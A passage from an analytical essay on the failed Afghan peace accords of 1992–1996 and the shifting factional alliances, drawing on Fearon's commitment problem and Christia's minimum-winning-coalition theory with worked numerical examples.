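Massoud and Hekmatyar reached a truce on 21 May 1992 through a neutral guerrilla party. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the truce created a peacekeeping force to stand between their troops and barred high-ranking communists from the interim government, but did not settle their political disputes. Dawn's *Afghanistan signs draft pact with Hekmatyar's Hizb-i-Islami* (2016) includes a photograph of the two men meeting on 25 May at a rocket base east of Kabul, with a Pakistani minister and a Saudi mediator.

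After the talks, the government agreed to make Hekmatyar himself prime minister. On 29 May, rockets struck Mujaddidi's plane as it came in to land at Kabul, tearing off its nose cone and wounding the co-pilot. Mujaddidi blamed Hekmatyar's forces and former agents of Najibullah, and said Hekmatyar had earlier threatened to shoot the plane down. Human Rights Watch reports the accusation without establishing who fired. By the next day, Hezb-e Islami was again fighting Jamiat and Junbish in the south of the city.

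The plane was probably not the only obstacle, because Hekmatyar was still demanding that Dostum's militia leave Kabul. Massoud would have had to give up the ally who had helped him take the city, while Hekmatyar's army stayed within artillery range. Human Rights Watch notes that Dostum's departure might have allowed Hekmatyar to seize Kabul.

In early June, hundreds of Dostum's men also spread out across the capital to enforce the third ceasefire between Wahdat and Ittihad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Regime Fighters Move to Enforce Fragile Truce in Kabul*, the shelling stopped for a day, but the two factions refused to pull back, and someone reportedly tried to assassinate the militia's commander in Kabul. No opponent of Massoud could regard Dostum's men as neutral.

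Hekmatyar probably lacked the troops to take Kabul, and Human Rights Watch believes he bombarded the city heavily in August to force the government into a compromise. Pakistan then pressed Rabbani into a ceasefire, which gave the Peshawar Accord its best opportunity. The ceasefire brought more than three months of general peace, according to *Mujahidin Attempts to Govern, 1992-95*, in the Library of Congress' Country Studies work on Afghanistan, and Wahdat received two cabinet posts.

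### Rabbani stays on

Rabbani's four-month term as president ended on 28 October 1992. The accord required a national assembly to choose what came next, but the parties had not organised one. According to the *Final report on the situation of human rights in Afghanistan* by the UN's special rapporteur, Ermacora (1993), a commission with two members from each of nine parties was supposed to convene the assembly but had not finished its work. The Leadership Council, made up of the party leaders, therefore extended Rabbani's presidency by 45 days, to 15 December. The assembly did not meet until 29 December.

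The government had a reasonable excuse for extending Rabbani's term, since the parties themselves had partly caused the delay and the council of leaders had approved the extension. But the accord ruled out extending the term by even a day, and Rabbani stayed in office more than two months longer.

The assembly that elected Rabbani did more damage than the delay. The leaders of five of the nine parties boycotted it, and Rabbani, the only candidate, won by 916 votes to 59. His opponents complained of bribery, said that someone had removed the box for negative votes, and claimed that organisers had dragged in shopkeepers, bodyguards and drivers to vote. The government admitted some procedural irregularities. Ermacora, who could not get to Kabul, obtained a video recording. It showed a single ballot box during the voting, with Rabbani's picture on it, and a second box, for the count, only afterwards.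 Ermacora was reluctant to accept the result as a valid basis for a peaceful political settlement, and thought it had caused a new round of fighting.

The sources disagree about who started that round of fighting. Ermacora reports that the government launched an offensive on 19 January 1993 to capture positions held by Hezb-e Islami and Wahdat. Human Rights Watch (1994) says the ceasefire broke down that day because Hezb-e Islami resumed its rocket attacks. Both put the deaths at about 1,000 or more. If Ermacora is right, Rabbani first broke the limit on his term and then attacked the parties that objected. But Hekmatyar had been shelling Kabul months before the extension, so the dispute over it cannot explain the fighting in the war's first summer.

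### Islamabad and Jalalabad

Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran feared that the turmoil would spread to them and pressed the leaders to negotiate. On 7 March 1993 the leaders signed a new agreement in Islamabad. Ghafoorzai (1993), Afghanistan's acting representative at the United Nations, sent the Secretary-General the full text with his *Letter dated 17 March 1993 from the Charge d'Affaires a.i.*

The Islamabad Accord was much more thorough than its predecessor. Rabbani would remain president, and Hekmatyar or his nominee would be prime minister, in an 18-month government. An election commission would organise a constituent assembly within eight months and general elections after that. The parties would cease fire immediately and release their prisoners. A Defence Council, with two members from each party, would build a national army, control its operations, and take heavy weapons from every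 party so they could be moved out of range of Kabul.

The leaders did not agree on who would control the army in the meantime. An annex gave the president supreme command of the armed forces, while the main text gave operational control to the Defence Council. The leaders did not specify who would set up the council, though Najam Sethi, a Pakistani journalist writing at the time, assumed Hekmatyar would. They also set no deadline or order for the parties to surrender their heavy weapons.

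The leaders could not agree on a defence minister either. Rabbani wanted to keep Massoud, but Hekmatyar argued that no party should hold both the presidency and the defence ministry, as the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan Rivals Agree on Power-Sharing Plan* reported. The quarrel delayed the signing for hours, and the leaders finally left the post open. A Western diplomat warned that this would endanger the whole accord, according to an agency report in The Independent.

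Eight parties are listed as signatories, two of them with reservations about the length of Rabbani's term. Junbish, which had one of the largest armies in the country, did not sign. Massoud did not sign in his own name, although the main dispute was over the fate of his ministry.

A commission made up of the parties and the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, was to monitor the ceasefire. But it had no troops, and PA-X's *Afghan Peace Accord (Islamabad Accord)* records no enforcement mechanism, international force or foreign signatory. Rabbani's spokesman had told The Herald that the leaders' sincerity "gives assurance that whatever was decided will be implemented". A spokesman for Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, more realistically told reporters, "You can't go to their country and stand over them." In place of outside enforcement, the leaders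 travelled to Mecca to confirm their commitment.

Wahdat was firing rockets at government areas again two days after the signing, according to Country Studies' *The Islamabad and Jalalabad Accords, March-April 1993*. Rabbani insisted on a veto over Hekmatyar's choice of ministers. Hekmatyar demanded Massoud's removal and all-party commissions to oversee the ministries of defence, the interior and foreign affairs. Rabbani was attacked when he tried to meet Hekmatyar in a Kabul suburb. Country Studies dates Hekmatyar's next major offensive to 24 April, and Human Rights Watch dates the final collapse of the ceasefire to 11 May.

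The council that governed Jalalabad then invited the leaders to a conference and confined them to the building for three weeks. The agreement they reached around 20 May largely restored the Islamabad terms, except that Hekmatyar would chair a commission running the interior ministry and Rabbani one running defence. The interior commission was to have two members from every province. Country Studies calls the arrangement a "charade" meant to swamp Massoud's authority. Massoud resigned as defence minister.

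The Los Angeles Times' *Battle Rages Despite Cease-Fire Accord* reported that the warring factions kept shelling and bombing Kabul after Massoud had agreed to step down. A truce took hold on 23 May, but the Los Angeles Times' *Renewed Fighting in Kabul Shatters Truce* soon described new battles in the west of the city and at Paghman. For the rest of 1993, the fighting near Kabul was mostly occasional rocket fire, apart from heavy clashes between Ittihad and Wahdat. Hekmatyar was prime minister but kept his headquarters at Charasyab, south of the city. At the start of 1994, he and Dostum, who had changed sides, attacked the capital together, ending any pretense that the Jalalabad agreement was in force.

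### The United Nations tries again

Mahmoud Mestiri, a former Tunisian foreign minister, led the UN mission that began work in early 1994. Unlike the Pakistani mediators, he consulted widely. The United Nations (1994) reported that his team had held private meetings and large public gatherings, collected peace plans and letters, and met Rabbani, Hekmatyar, Massoud, Mazari, Dostum and Ismail Khan. Dostum had not been a party to either earlier accord.

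The plan that emerged by the end of the year called for a broad council to take over from Rabbani, oversee a ceasefire and set up a national security force that would collect the heavy weapons. This improved on the Islamabad Accord, because the weapons would go to a separate force rather than to a committee of the parties that owned them. But the force did not exist, and the same parties would have to agree on the council that was to create it.

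Rabbani agreed in principle to hand over power in early 1995. In February the Taliban drove Hekmatyar, Rabbani's most persistent enemy, from the edge of Kabul. Rabbani had made the promise under siege, and when the military balance improved he dropped it and stayed in office past the handover date.

### Why a promise was not enough

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some division of it that both prefer to war. James Fearon, an American political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why leaders fight anyway, and one of his answers is the commitment problem.

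The problem is acute in a civil war because the rivals can form one government only if they give up their separate armies. Whoever controls the new army could then break its promises to the weaker side. The weaker side foresees this while it still has its weapons, so it may fight now, even if the offer is generous and the stronger side currently intends to honour it.

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter used this argument to explain why 55% of wars between states ended at the bargaining table between 1940 and 1990, but only 20% of civil wars did. States can make peace and keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband theirs. Walter found that negotiations tended to succeed when an outside power guaranteed both sides' safety while they merged or disbanded their forces.

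An invented example shows how much trust such a settlement needs. Suppose that a weak party is promised 25% of power if it disarms. If its stronger rival betrays it afterwards, it gets 5%. If it fights on, it can expect the equivalent of 14% after subtracting the costs of war. Let *p* be the chance, in the weak party's opinion, that its rival will keep the promise. Disarming is then worth 25*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and the weak party accepts only if

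25*p* + 5(1 − *p*) ≥ 14, which means that *p* ≥ 9/20, or 45%.

A party that sees a 40% chance of the promise being kept will fight, even though a kept promise would give it almost twice as much as war would. The stronger party also loses, because it would have 75% under the agreement and might have only 55% after a war.

Offering the weaker party more does not solve the problem. If it is promised 40%, it needs only about a 26% chance that its rival will keep its word. But the stronger party then gains 35 points by cheating instead of 20, so the promise is harder to believe. Something similar happened in Kabul, where Hekmatyar's opponents offered him first the premiership for his deputy, then the premiership for himself, then the interior ministry as well. None of these offers limited what Massoud's troops could do to him once he was inside the city.

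An outside enforcer can change the calculation by punishing cheating or protecting the victim. If the punishment would take 40 points from the stronger party and is more than 50% likely, that party can expect to lose by cheating, and the weak party has good reason to raise its estimate of *p*. The enforcer could protect the victim, for instance, by guarding a safe area or holding the heavy weapons itself. If the weak party could be sure of 12% even after a betrayal, it would need only about a 15% chance that the promise would hold.

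No outside power guaranteed the agreements in Afghanistan. The victors relied instead on monitors, oaths or the fighters of a neutral party. The foreign sponsors of the Islamabad Accord were poorly placed to act as neutral guarantors because each had its own client among the parties. Even willing outsiders might have failed. Walter's critics point out that foreign powers may prefer to guarantee the settlements that are most likely to hold anyway, so her figures could overstate how much a guarantee would have helped in Kabul.

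The distrust was mutual. Massoud could reasonably fear that Hezb-e Islami, once it controlled the interior ministry, would arm its men inside the capital as it had in April 1992.

By this argument, the absence of a dominant faction was dangerous because the factions expected that whoever gained control of the state would soon become stronger than the rest. Equality itself was not the danger, since equals who expect to stay equal can punish each other for cheating. A dominant faction in April 1992 would have been no more trustworthy, but its rivals would have had less to gain by fighting it.

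Fearon also showed that war can start because the two sides disagree about their relative strength, and each has reason to exaggerate its own. There are signs of this in Kabul. Days before the battle for the city, the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted Massoud describing Hekmatyar's forces as "just small, scattered groups". He thought that if Hekmatyar were stronger, he would already have entered the capital. But Hekmatyar's party, Hezb-e Islami, was still on the city's edge almost three years later. If Massoud believed what he said, he had little reason to offer Hekmatyar much.

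### Would any guarantee have satisfied Hekmatyar?

A simpler explanation of the failures is that Hekmatyar wanted to rule alone. Human Rights Watch describes his constant demands for a disproportionate share of power, which made unity difficult even before Najibullah fell. In the example above, such a man would put a much higher value on fighting. If he thought war was worth 30% to him, he would need a 125% chance that the promise would hold, so no enforcer could give him enough assurance.

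Much of Hekmatyar's record supports this account. Other leaders offered the premiership to his party in April 1992 and to him in May 1992 and March 1993, and he was attacking Kabul soon after each offer. Fear of betrayal explains why a party would keep its weapons and stay outside the city, but not why it would bombard a government that its leader had just been invited to head. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Najibullah's fall, Hekmatyar had accepted an interim council but demanded that no UN peacekeepers come with it. A leader whose main worry was betrayal should have wanted them. Still, many Afghans would have objected to foreign troops so soon after the Soviet occupation, and Hekmatyar had not yet lost the battle for Kabul.

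Hekmatyar's offers to compromise are weak evidence that he would have accepted less than full power, because they would have required him to give up little. On 23 April 1992 he proposed an interim council that would exclude both himself and Massoud and hold elections within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radical Afghan Leader Offers Compromise* (1992). In early 1993 his party suggested a six-month government whose members could not stand in the elections that followed. The 1992 council was to consist of commanders based around Kabul, which would have kept out Massoud, his strongest rival, just as Massoud's troops were closing in. Despite making that offer, Hekmatyar still threatened to attack the city unless it surrendered to him.

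Hekmatyar's demands are hard to interpret because most of them concerned who commanded the troops in Kabul. Removing Dostum's militia and Massoud would have made the city both safer for Hekmatyar to enter and easier for him to seize.

Massoud's resignation in May 1993 came closest to testing whether meeting Hekmatyar's main demand would bring him into Kabul. Hekmatyar had refused to enter the city while Massoud headed the defence ministry, as an agency report in The Independent noted, but he still stayed out after Massoud resigned. Country Studies attributes this to his own caution and his preference for the command post at Charasyab, which would mean that he had won his main demand and still would not govern. Human Rights Watch attributes it to opposition from forces loyal to Massoud, and sometimes from Dostum's. In that case, the resignation had changed very little on the ground, and Hekmatyar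 had good reason to stay away.

Hekmatyar's later conduct suggests that he was open to sharing power when he had little to gain from fighting. With the Taliban besieging Kabul, he joined Rabbani's government under a pact described in Gulf News' *May 24, 1996*. In 2016 he made peace with another Afghan government. BBC's *Afghanistan signs deal with militant Hekmatyar* quotes an editor's view that he expected to matter more as a politician in Kabul than as the leader of a few fighters in the mountains. By contrast, he attacked in January 1994, when Dostum's support had greatly improved his chances. Most likely, he wanted sole power but would settle for a share when he had to, and until 1995 he thought he did not have to. A guarantee alone would probably not have changed his mind in the spring of 1992, but it might have after August, when he had failed to break into the city and a ceasefire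 was holding.

Better evidence could settle the matter. Records of Hezb-e Islami's internal discussions or its dealings with the ISI might show whether Hekmatyar's advisers talked about the danger of entering Kabul or the prospects of capturing it. Notes from the Islamabad and Jalalabad talks might show whether he asked for guarantees of his safety and what he offered in return. His answer to a serious offer of neutral troops after August 1992 would have been the most telling evidence, but no government was willing to send them.

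Even if Hekmatyar wanted total power, that would leave much of the agreements' failure unexplained. Rabbani overstayed his term in 1992 and kept the presidency in 1995. Ittihad and Wahdat repeatedly broke ceasefires while fighting each other. Wahdat, which wanted autonomy and a share of the cabinet rather than control of the country, signed the Islamabad Accord and was firing rockets two days later.

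## Why the factions kept changing allies

Ethnicity and religion alone do not explain why the factions changed allies, since their leaders switched sides without changing either. In April 1992, Mazari's party, Wahdat, joined Massoud and Dostum in the alliance that overthrew Najibullah. In March 1993, Wahdat fired rockets at government positions held by its former allies. By January 1994, Dostum had also turned on Massoud and was attacking Kabul alongside Hekmatyar, whom he had earlier helped drive out of the city. By the end of 1996, Dostum, Hekmatyar and Mazari's successor had all sided with Massoud against the Taliban.

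### Who left whom, 1992–1998

| Date | Who changed sides | What had just changed |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 1992 | Dostum left Najibullah and joined Massoud and Wahdat | Moscow had stopped supplying Kabul |
| May–July 1992 | Wahdat fought Ittihad, then Jamiat | Najibullah had gone; Massoud and Dostum held most ministries |
| August–September 1992 | Wahdat entered Rabbani's government | Hekmatyar had failed to break into the city |
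| January 1993 | Wahdat joined Hekmatyar against the government | Rabbani had won a disputed election; Massoud was attacking Hezb-e Islami |
| 1993 | Jamiat's northern branch left Junbish | Dostum was gaining control of the north |
| January 1994 | Dostum left Massoud and joined Hekmatyar | Kabul still refused Junbish a share of power |
| Autumn 1994 | Part of Wahdat went over to Massoud | Its leader, Akbari, had lost a party election |
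| May 1996 | Hekmatyar joined Rabbani's government | The Taliban had taken his bases and were besieging Kabul |
| Autumn 1996 | Dostum and most of Wahdat rejoined Massoud | The Taliban had captured Kabul |
| May 1997 | Malik, a Junbish leader, joined the Taliban and turned on them two days later | The Taliban were advancing north, then entered Mazar-e Sharif |
| September 1998 | Akbari joined the Taliban | The Taliban had taken Mazar-e Sharif and Bamyan |

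Wahdat first turned to Massoud because the Sunni parties in Peshawar had rebuffed it. Ibrahimi (2009) reports in *The Dissipation of Political Capital among Afghanistan's Hazaras* that Wahdat demanded a quarter of the power in any future government, and that some of the Sunni parties replied that the Shia were not a significant community. In Bamyan, in the central highlands, Wahdat's council debated for three days and adopted a new strategy of seeking an alliance of the country's historically deprived ethnic groups and dealing with commanders in the provinces instead of party leaders in Pakistan. Wahdat sent out fifty delegations. The resulting agreement was named after Jabal Seraj, north of Kabul, where one of the last rounds of talks took place in April 1992. Massoud was to head a joint council, with Mohammad Mohaqiq of Wahdat as his deputy and Dostum in charge of military affairs.

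Ibrahimi writes that this alliance collapsed as its members tried to take control of Kabul. That is truer of Wahdat than of Junbish, which kept fighting Hekmatyar alongside Jamiat. Hazara residents of the capital had armed themselves and seized buildings and whole quarters as Najibullah fell. Wahdat arrived a couple of weeks later to take charge of them. *Political Mobilization among the Hazara of Afghanistan* estimates that the party then controlled half of the city. According to Human Rights Watch, Wahdat attacked Jamiat's positions in July. In August Hekmatyar bombarded Wahdat's districts along with everyone else's, and Wahdat moved back towards the government. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada records that the party joined the provisional government that year.

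Wahdat did not stay long. A week after heavy fighting resumed in January 1993, it entered the battle on Hekmatyar's side, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan Faces Disintegration As Rebel Factions Fight Each Other* reported. Mazari had good reason to help Hekmatyar, even though Hekmatyar had been shelling him five months before. If Massoud had cleared Hezb-e Islami from the south of the city, Wahdat would have faced him alone in the west.

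Dostum's break with Massoud took longer. Giustozzi recounts that the northern leaders sent delegations to Kabul in 1992 but were told that their movement, Junbish, had no right to join the talks because it was not a political party. They turned it into one and held its first congress on 1 June. The government in Kabul still kept them out, partly because it expected the northern coalition to fall apart and partly because former communist officers dominated it. Massoud also saw Junbish as an obstacle to extending his own control. Through 1993 the mediators left Dostum out of the peace agreements, Jamiat's northern branch deserted him, and the two sides' followers began to clash in the north. In Giustozzi's view, Dostum's first aim when he attacked Kabul in January 1994 was to force the government to accommodate Junbish's demands.

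Wahdat was divided over which side to take. Muhammad Akbari, a senior cleric in the party, wanted it to support Rabbani and Massoud and opposed working with Dostum. In September 1994 he lost a leadership vote to Mazari by 43 to 33, but his supporters won control of the party's military and cultural committees, which they hoped to use in Rabbani's favour. A few weeks later Mazari accused Akbari of planning a coup and drove him and his allies in Mohseni's Harakat out of western Kabul. They fled to Massoud's part of the city. Mazari's side alleged that Massoud had been paying for as many as 20,000 troops to install Akbari, but Ibrahimi found that the details of the plot remained unknown.

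The Taliban killed Mazari in March 1995. His successor, Karim Khalili, rebuilt Wahdat in the highlands and joined Massoud and Dostum in what became known as the Northern Alliance. In May 1997 one of its Uzbek leaders, Abdul Malik Pahlawan, agreed to share power with the Taliban and let them into Mazar-e Sharif. MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* reports that he changed his mind within two days, once he saw that his group would have less power than he had hoped. He then joined two other ethnic groups in the area and fought the Taliban off.

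### The smallest alliance that can win

Fotini Christia, a political scientist at MIT, began with these reversals and built a general theory of civil wars with more than two sides. Her book *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* argues that every group wants to be on the winning side and to get as much power as possible when the winners divide it. Each extra partner makes victory more likely but reduces everyone else's share. Groups therefore do best in a minimum winning coalition, the smallest alliance strong enough to win.

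A hypothetical example shows how this leads factions to change sides. Suppose groups A, B and C have strengths of 45, 30 and 25. Any two can defeat the third, and the winners divide the spoils in proportion to their strength.

| Strengths | If A and B win | If A and C win | If B and C win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 45, B 30, C 25 | A 60%, B 40% | A 64%, C 36% | B 55%, C 45% |
| A 25, B 45, C 30 | A 36%, B 64% | A 45%, C 55% | B 60%, C 40% |

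At first B and C both do best with each other, so the two weaker groups ally against the strongest. The war goes well for them, leaving A at 25, B at 45 and C at 30. C would now get 40% by staying with B and 55% by joining A, and A would much rather have C as a partner than B. C therefore joins A, the group it has just helped to beat, although nobody's beliefs or ethnic identity have changed.

Fear also gives C a reason to leave B for A. A weaker ally cannot hold a stronger one to its promises after victory (the commitment problem), and the stronger one may then purge or subjugate it. B was only slightly stronger than C at first, but is now 50 percent stronger. In an alliance with A, C would be the stronger partner. Christia concludes that a weaker ally will often desert an alliance that is close to winning and prolong the war. Groups join the strongest side in large numbers only when it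 seems about to win regardless of what they do, as Akbari did when the Taliban took Bamyan.

Christia explains splits within groups in a similar way. Each group is made up of smaller units whose local leaders come from different regions or quarreled before the war. These units trust one another more than they trust outside allies, and the group can punish those who leave. Victories hold the units together, but a defeat usually hurts some more than others, and the leaders who have suffered most may leave, join the enemy or try to take over the group. Each of these moves shifts the balance of power and can set off another round of alliances.

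Wahdat's split in 1994 fits part of this account. The party was a merger of older organisations, and its members still voted largely along the old lines. All the council members from Nasr, Mazari's former group, voted for him, while most of those from Pasdaran, the other large group, supported Akbari. But Ibrahimi says the two men were quarrelling about which side to take in the war, and he does not attribute the split to uneven losses.

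Christia expects "constant defection, alliance reconfiguration, and group fractionalization" unless one group is strong enough to win alone. This is closer than Krause's work to the general claim about coalitions with no dominant member, but it covers only part of that claim. She explains how a war among several groups develops once it has begun, but not why groups that have just won together start to fight.

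Christia's idea of dominance also differs from Krause's. A group with 60% of all strength can win alone against rivals with 25% and 15%, but Krause would not call it dominant because its nearest rival has more than a third of its strength. A group with 40%, facing five rivals with 12% each, is dominant by Krause's measure but could lose to the five together. Christia's test seems better for a war in which any group may ally with any other. It is also much harder to pass, and no party in Kabul came near passing it in 1992.

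### Interviews, maps and fifty-three wars

Christia spent two years doing field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia, where, according to MIT News, she interviewed dozens of political leaders and warlords, including former Taliban leaders. For the Afghan war, she also drew on fatwas and decrees from the time, American diplomatic cables and the testimony of Afghan detainees at Guantanamo Bay. To measure power, she digitised declassified Soviet maps of the provinces and traced how much territory each group held as the war went on.

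Territory is a reasonable measure of a faction's power in the country as a whole, but a poor one in Kabul, which Hekmatyar could hit with rockets from the outskirts. Interviews can also mislead, because a commander explaining years later why he changed sides may prefer to sound shrewd rather than frightened or bribed.

She then looked beyond these two countries at 53 civil wars that each had several sides and at least 1,000 battle deaths. On average, alliances changed about 0.33 times a year, and 46% of the original warring parties in each war split at least once. Forty-five of the wars had at least one change of alliance, and 27 had three or more. Every group held together in only six of the wars.

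These figures make it hard to argue that fixed identities decide who fights beside whom, because alliances would then rarely change. They do not show that the balance of power decides it instead, since a new foreign patron or a quarrel between two leaders could also break up an alliance. The average of 0.33 changes a year is also only one every three years. Alliances in Afghanistan changed much more often. There were at least six changes in the six and a half years after April 1992, not counting splits inside parties. That is nearly three times the average rate, although Christia may count changes differently.

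Comparisons between wars provide better support. When groups are about equally strong, a small gain or loss can change which alliances can win, so Christia expects more changes of side in such wars than in those where a strong government faces weak rebels, and her data support this. Steinwand and Metternich (2020), in *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, tested a similar trade-off between pooling strength and dividing the spoils. They found that armed groups were more likely to cooperate informally when the partners were evenly matched and their joint strength was not too great, which is roughly what a group worried about a stronger ally would prefer.

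### Why prolong a war you are winning?

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) published three reviews of Christia's book with her replies. Costantino Pischedda objected that she had borrowed the minimum winning coalition from the study of elections, where a majority wins at once. In a war, he argued, a narrow advantage takes a long time to turn into victory. Losses are heavier as a result, and one piece of bad luck can reverse the outcome. A group that cared about these losses and risks might well stay in an alliance larger than it needed.

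The example above shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. If C stays with B, it has a 75% chance of winning 40% of the spoils, which is worth 30 points. If it joins A, it has a 55% chance of winning 55%, which is also worth 30 points (before rounding, the share is 30/55). This is no coincidence. If a group has strength *s* and its alliance has strength *S*, both as fractions of the total, its expected gain is

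*S* × (*s*/*S*) = *s*.

The alliance's strength cancels out, so no faction can gain by changing partners. If changing sides also prolongs the war, faction C should keep its current partners.

Christia replied that a group must weigh the losses from a longer war against the risk that, if it wins as the weaker partner, its ally will destroy it. Adding this risk to the example restores her result. If there is a one-in-five chance that B will seize everything after a joint victory, staying with B is worth 24 points to C. Joining the weaker A is still worth 30, so C changes sides unless the longer war would reduce that value by more than 6 points. On these assumptions, the theory depends on fear of the stronger partner, because the wish for a larger share is not enough to break up an alliance.

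That fear plausibly explains Wahdat's move in January 1993. It also helps explain how Dostum could join Hekmatyar, who had been demanding since May 1992 that Dostum's militia leave Kabul. Dostum had no reason to trust Hekmatyar, but he had less reason to fear a party that held no large city than one that held the capital and was trying to extend its control over the north. The explanation fits less well with what happened next, because Hekmatyar, Dostum and Wahdat together failed to take Kabul from Massoud in 1994, so they were not a winning coalition. They may have misjudged their strength, or Dostum may never have aimed at outright victory, if Giustozzi is right that he was fighting for a place in the government.

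Pischedda complained that the case studies generally have this problem, because Christia often shows that a weak member left a growing alliance without showing that the alliance had become the stronger side, or that no smaller alliance could have won. Christia answered that her book offers objective measures of each alliance's power, but conceded that nobody can definitively establish whether an alliance is a minimum winning coalition.

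Pischedda thought Bosnia plainly contradicted Christia's theory. In 1992 Bosnian Muslims and Croats fought together against the Bosnian Serbs, the strongest side, as the theory predicts. In 1993 they began fighting each other, although the Serbs were by then even stronger. Christia explains this by looking separately at the balance of power in eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia and Herzegovina. Pischedda asked when regional balances should matter more than the national one. He also pointed out that the Muslims and Croats made peace in 1994 because of heavy American pressure.

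Christia replied that regional leaders become important when a group is weak. She said that exactly when this happens needs more research, and that at either level the groups were responding to power rather than identity. Much of the objection remains, because if an analyst can choose the level after seeing who fought whom, almost any alliance will match some balance of power. The same difficulty arises in Afghanistan, where in late 1993 Dostum and Massoud were still allies in Kabul while their followers were clashing in the north. Her theory allows a foreign power to change the balance, but her reply does not discuss the American pressure.

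Pischedda listed other wars in which rebels fought one another while a far stronger government fought them all. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front destroyed a rival movement in the 1950s, when the Front had at most 20,000 regular fighters and France had 400,000 troops in the country. Christia answered that, under her theory, changes of side are less likely in such wars but still possible. Her theory therefore fits Afghanistan after April 1992 better than Afghanistan in the 1980s, when the mujahideen fought each other even while fighting the Soviet army.

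### How far ethnicity explains the war

Many observers understandably called this an ethnic war. Each of the five main parties recruited mostly from one ethnic group, and the main battles for Kabul were between these groups. Hezb-e Islami's Pashtuns fought Jamiat's Tajiks and Junbish's Uzbeks. Ittihad's Pashtuns fought Wahdat's Hazaras, who then fought Jamiat.

The alliances also crossed ethnic lines. In 1994 a Pashtun, an Uzbek and a Hazara leader together attacked a mainly Tajik party. In August 1992 Sayyaf's Ittihad joined Jamiat in shelling the positions of Hekmatyar's Hezb-e Islami, although Sayyaf and Hekmatyar were both Pashtuns. Christia argues that leaders choose their allies by weighing power, then justify the choice by stressing what they share with the new ally but not with the new enemy.

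Two of the reviewers, Paul Staniland and Zachariah Mampilly, thought Christia was attacking a view that hardly anyone held. Mampilly noted that the ancient Indian strategist Kautilya had already treated a neighbour's neighbour as a natural friend, and that even the war reporting quoted at the front of her book describes Afghans changing sides with little regard for ideology. Christia named several scholars who, in her reading, treat ethnic groups as solid blocs once a war begins. The dispute is partly about how much those scholars claim, since a scholar can believe that ethnicity makes people fight hard for their own side without believing that it determines which other groups that side will join.

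Staniland also asked why identity should hold a group together if it cannot hold an alliance together. Christia takes the groups as given, so her analysis leaves out the most interesting alliances, the ones that created the groups. She answered that every theory has to take something as given. Wahdat, for example, began as an alliance of hostile organisations, and if it had formed a few years later, Christia might have counted its creation as a change of alliance.

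Mampilly mainly criticised Christia for leaving out the ordinary fighters. When a commander of the Tamil Tigers in eastern Sri Lanka broke with the organisation and moved towards the government, many of his men deserted because they would not serve beside the enemy. In South Sudan, too, rebels abandoned leaders who had made deals with Khartoum. Christia replied that leaders have wide freedom to manipulate their followers, and that some desertions do not refute a theory about when leaders change sides. She added that the Tamil case supported her theory, since the eastern fighters had suffered heavier losses than the northern ones. That is a fair defence, but a leader who loses a third of his men by changing sides gains less power than the combined strength of the new allies would suggest.

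Followers sometimes limited their leaders' choices. When Mohseni kept his Harakat party out of Wahdat, a substantial part of his Hazara following left him to join it, some from hope and some under pressure. Akbari and other clerics opposed the alliance with Dostum and regarded the educated leftists around Mazari as godless communists. Their objection to the leftists was ideological, since they were fellow Hazaras.

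In the north, ethnic division was more a result of the conflict than its cause. Giustozzi shows that Uzbeks made up only 39% of Junbish's first executive council, which included eight Tajiks but no Pashtuns. When Jamiat's commander Atta left Junbish in 1993, the commanders who followed him were mostly Tajik, but their reasons were usually local feuds. Dostum had favoured certain Uzbek commanders, whose neighbours and enemies often happened to be Tajiks. In Faryab province, where both sides in the main feud were Uzbek, one side also joined Atta.

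People soon began to explain these quarrels in ethnic terms. By late 1993 many northerners expected a war between Uzbeks and Tajiks. General Mumin, the Tajik officer who had brought the weapons at Hairatan over to Dostum's side, died early in 1994, and some people immediately accused Dostum of killing him. Most of Mumin's staff, also Tajiks, joined Jamiat. By 2002 Uzbeks held 56% of the seats on Junbish's council and Tajiks held none. The fighting left the leaders with far fewer followers from other ethnic groups, though they had not set out to build ethnic parties.

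The feud between Ittihad and Wahdat is the best case for identity as a cause. Human Rights Watch gives no single explanation of how it began. Some observers blamed fighters who tore down posters of each other's leaders. A general working with the new government blamed the murder of four Wahdat leaders, followed by shots at an Ittihad commander's car. But Ittihad's members followed a strict Sunni creed that regards Shia Islam as heresy, and the two parties were still fighting in late 1993, after Wahdat had been both inside and outside the government. Their foreign patrons were rivals too. Iranian agents were helping Wahdat, and Saudi agents, official or private, were helping Ittihad, so it is hard to say how much of the feud was religious hatred.

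More recent research suggests that Christia went too far in dismissing what groups have in common. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, examined pairs of rebel groups that fought the same government between 1946 and 2015. Groups that claimed to fight for the same ideological cause were more likely to ally. Shared ethnicity had a smaller, less reliable effect and usually led only to informal cooperation.

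Ideology had mixed effects in Kabul. It helped keep Dostum and his former communists out of the government, which helped push him into the opposition. But Hekmatyar accepted him as an ally even though he had objected to those same communists for almost two years. Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami's common Islamist origins did not bring them together either.

### Do rebels attack their own people first?

Balcells and her colleagues offer a reason why shared ethnicity does so little to unite rebels. Rebel groups from the same ethnic group usually have compatible aims, but they also compete for the same recruits and supporters. Pischedda had already based a theory of war between rebel groups on this rivalry in *Conflict Among Rebels* (2020).

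Pischedda observes that people tend to support whichever organisation fights for their ethnic group. An organisation that destroys a rival of the same ethnicity can therefore expect to absorb most of the rival's fighters, money and sympathisers, and become more dangerous to the government. Both sides know this, so each is tempted to attack and afraid of being attacked. Usually the government is too great a threat for them to risk fighting each other. When that threat recedes and a rival looks easy to beat, the stronger group has a "window of opportunity" and may try to eliminate its competitors. A group may also attack out of desperation if it is rapidly losing ground to a rival of the same ethnicity and expects to be destroyed later. Pischedda's main evidence comes from Eritrea and Tigray, where he interviewed former rebel leaders.

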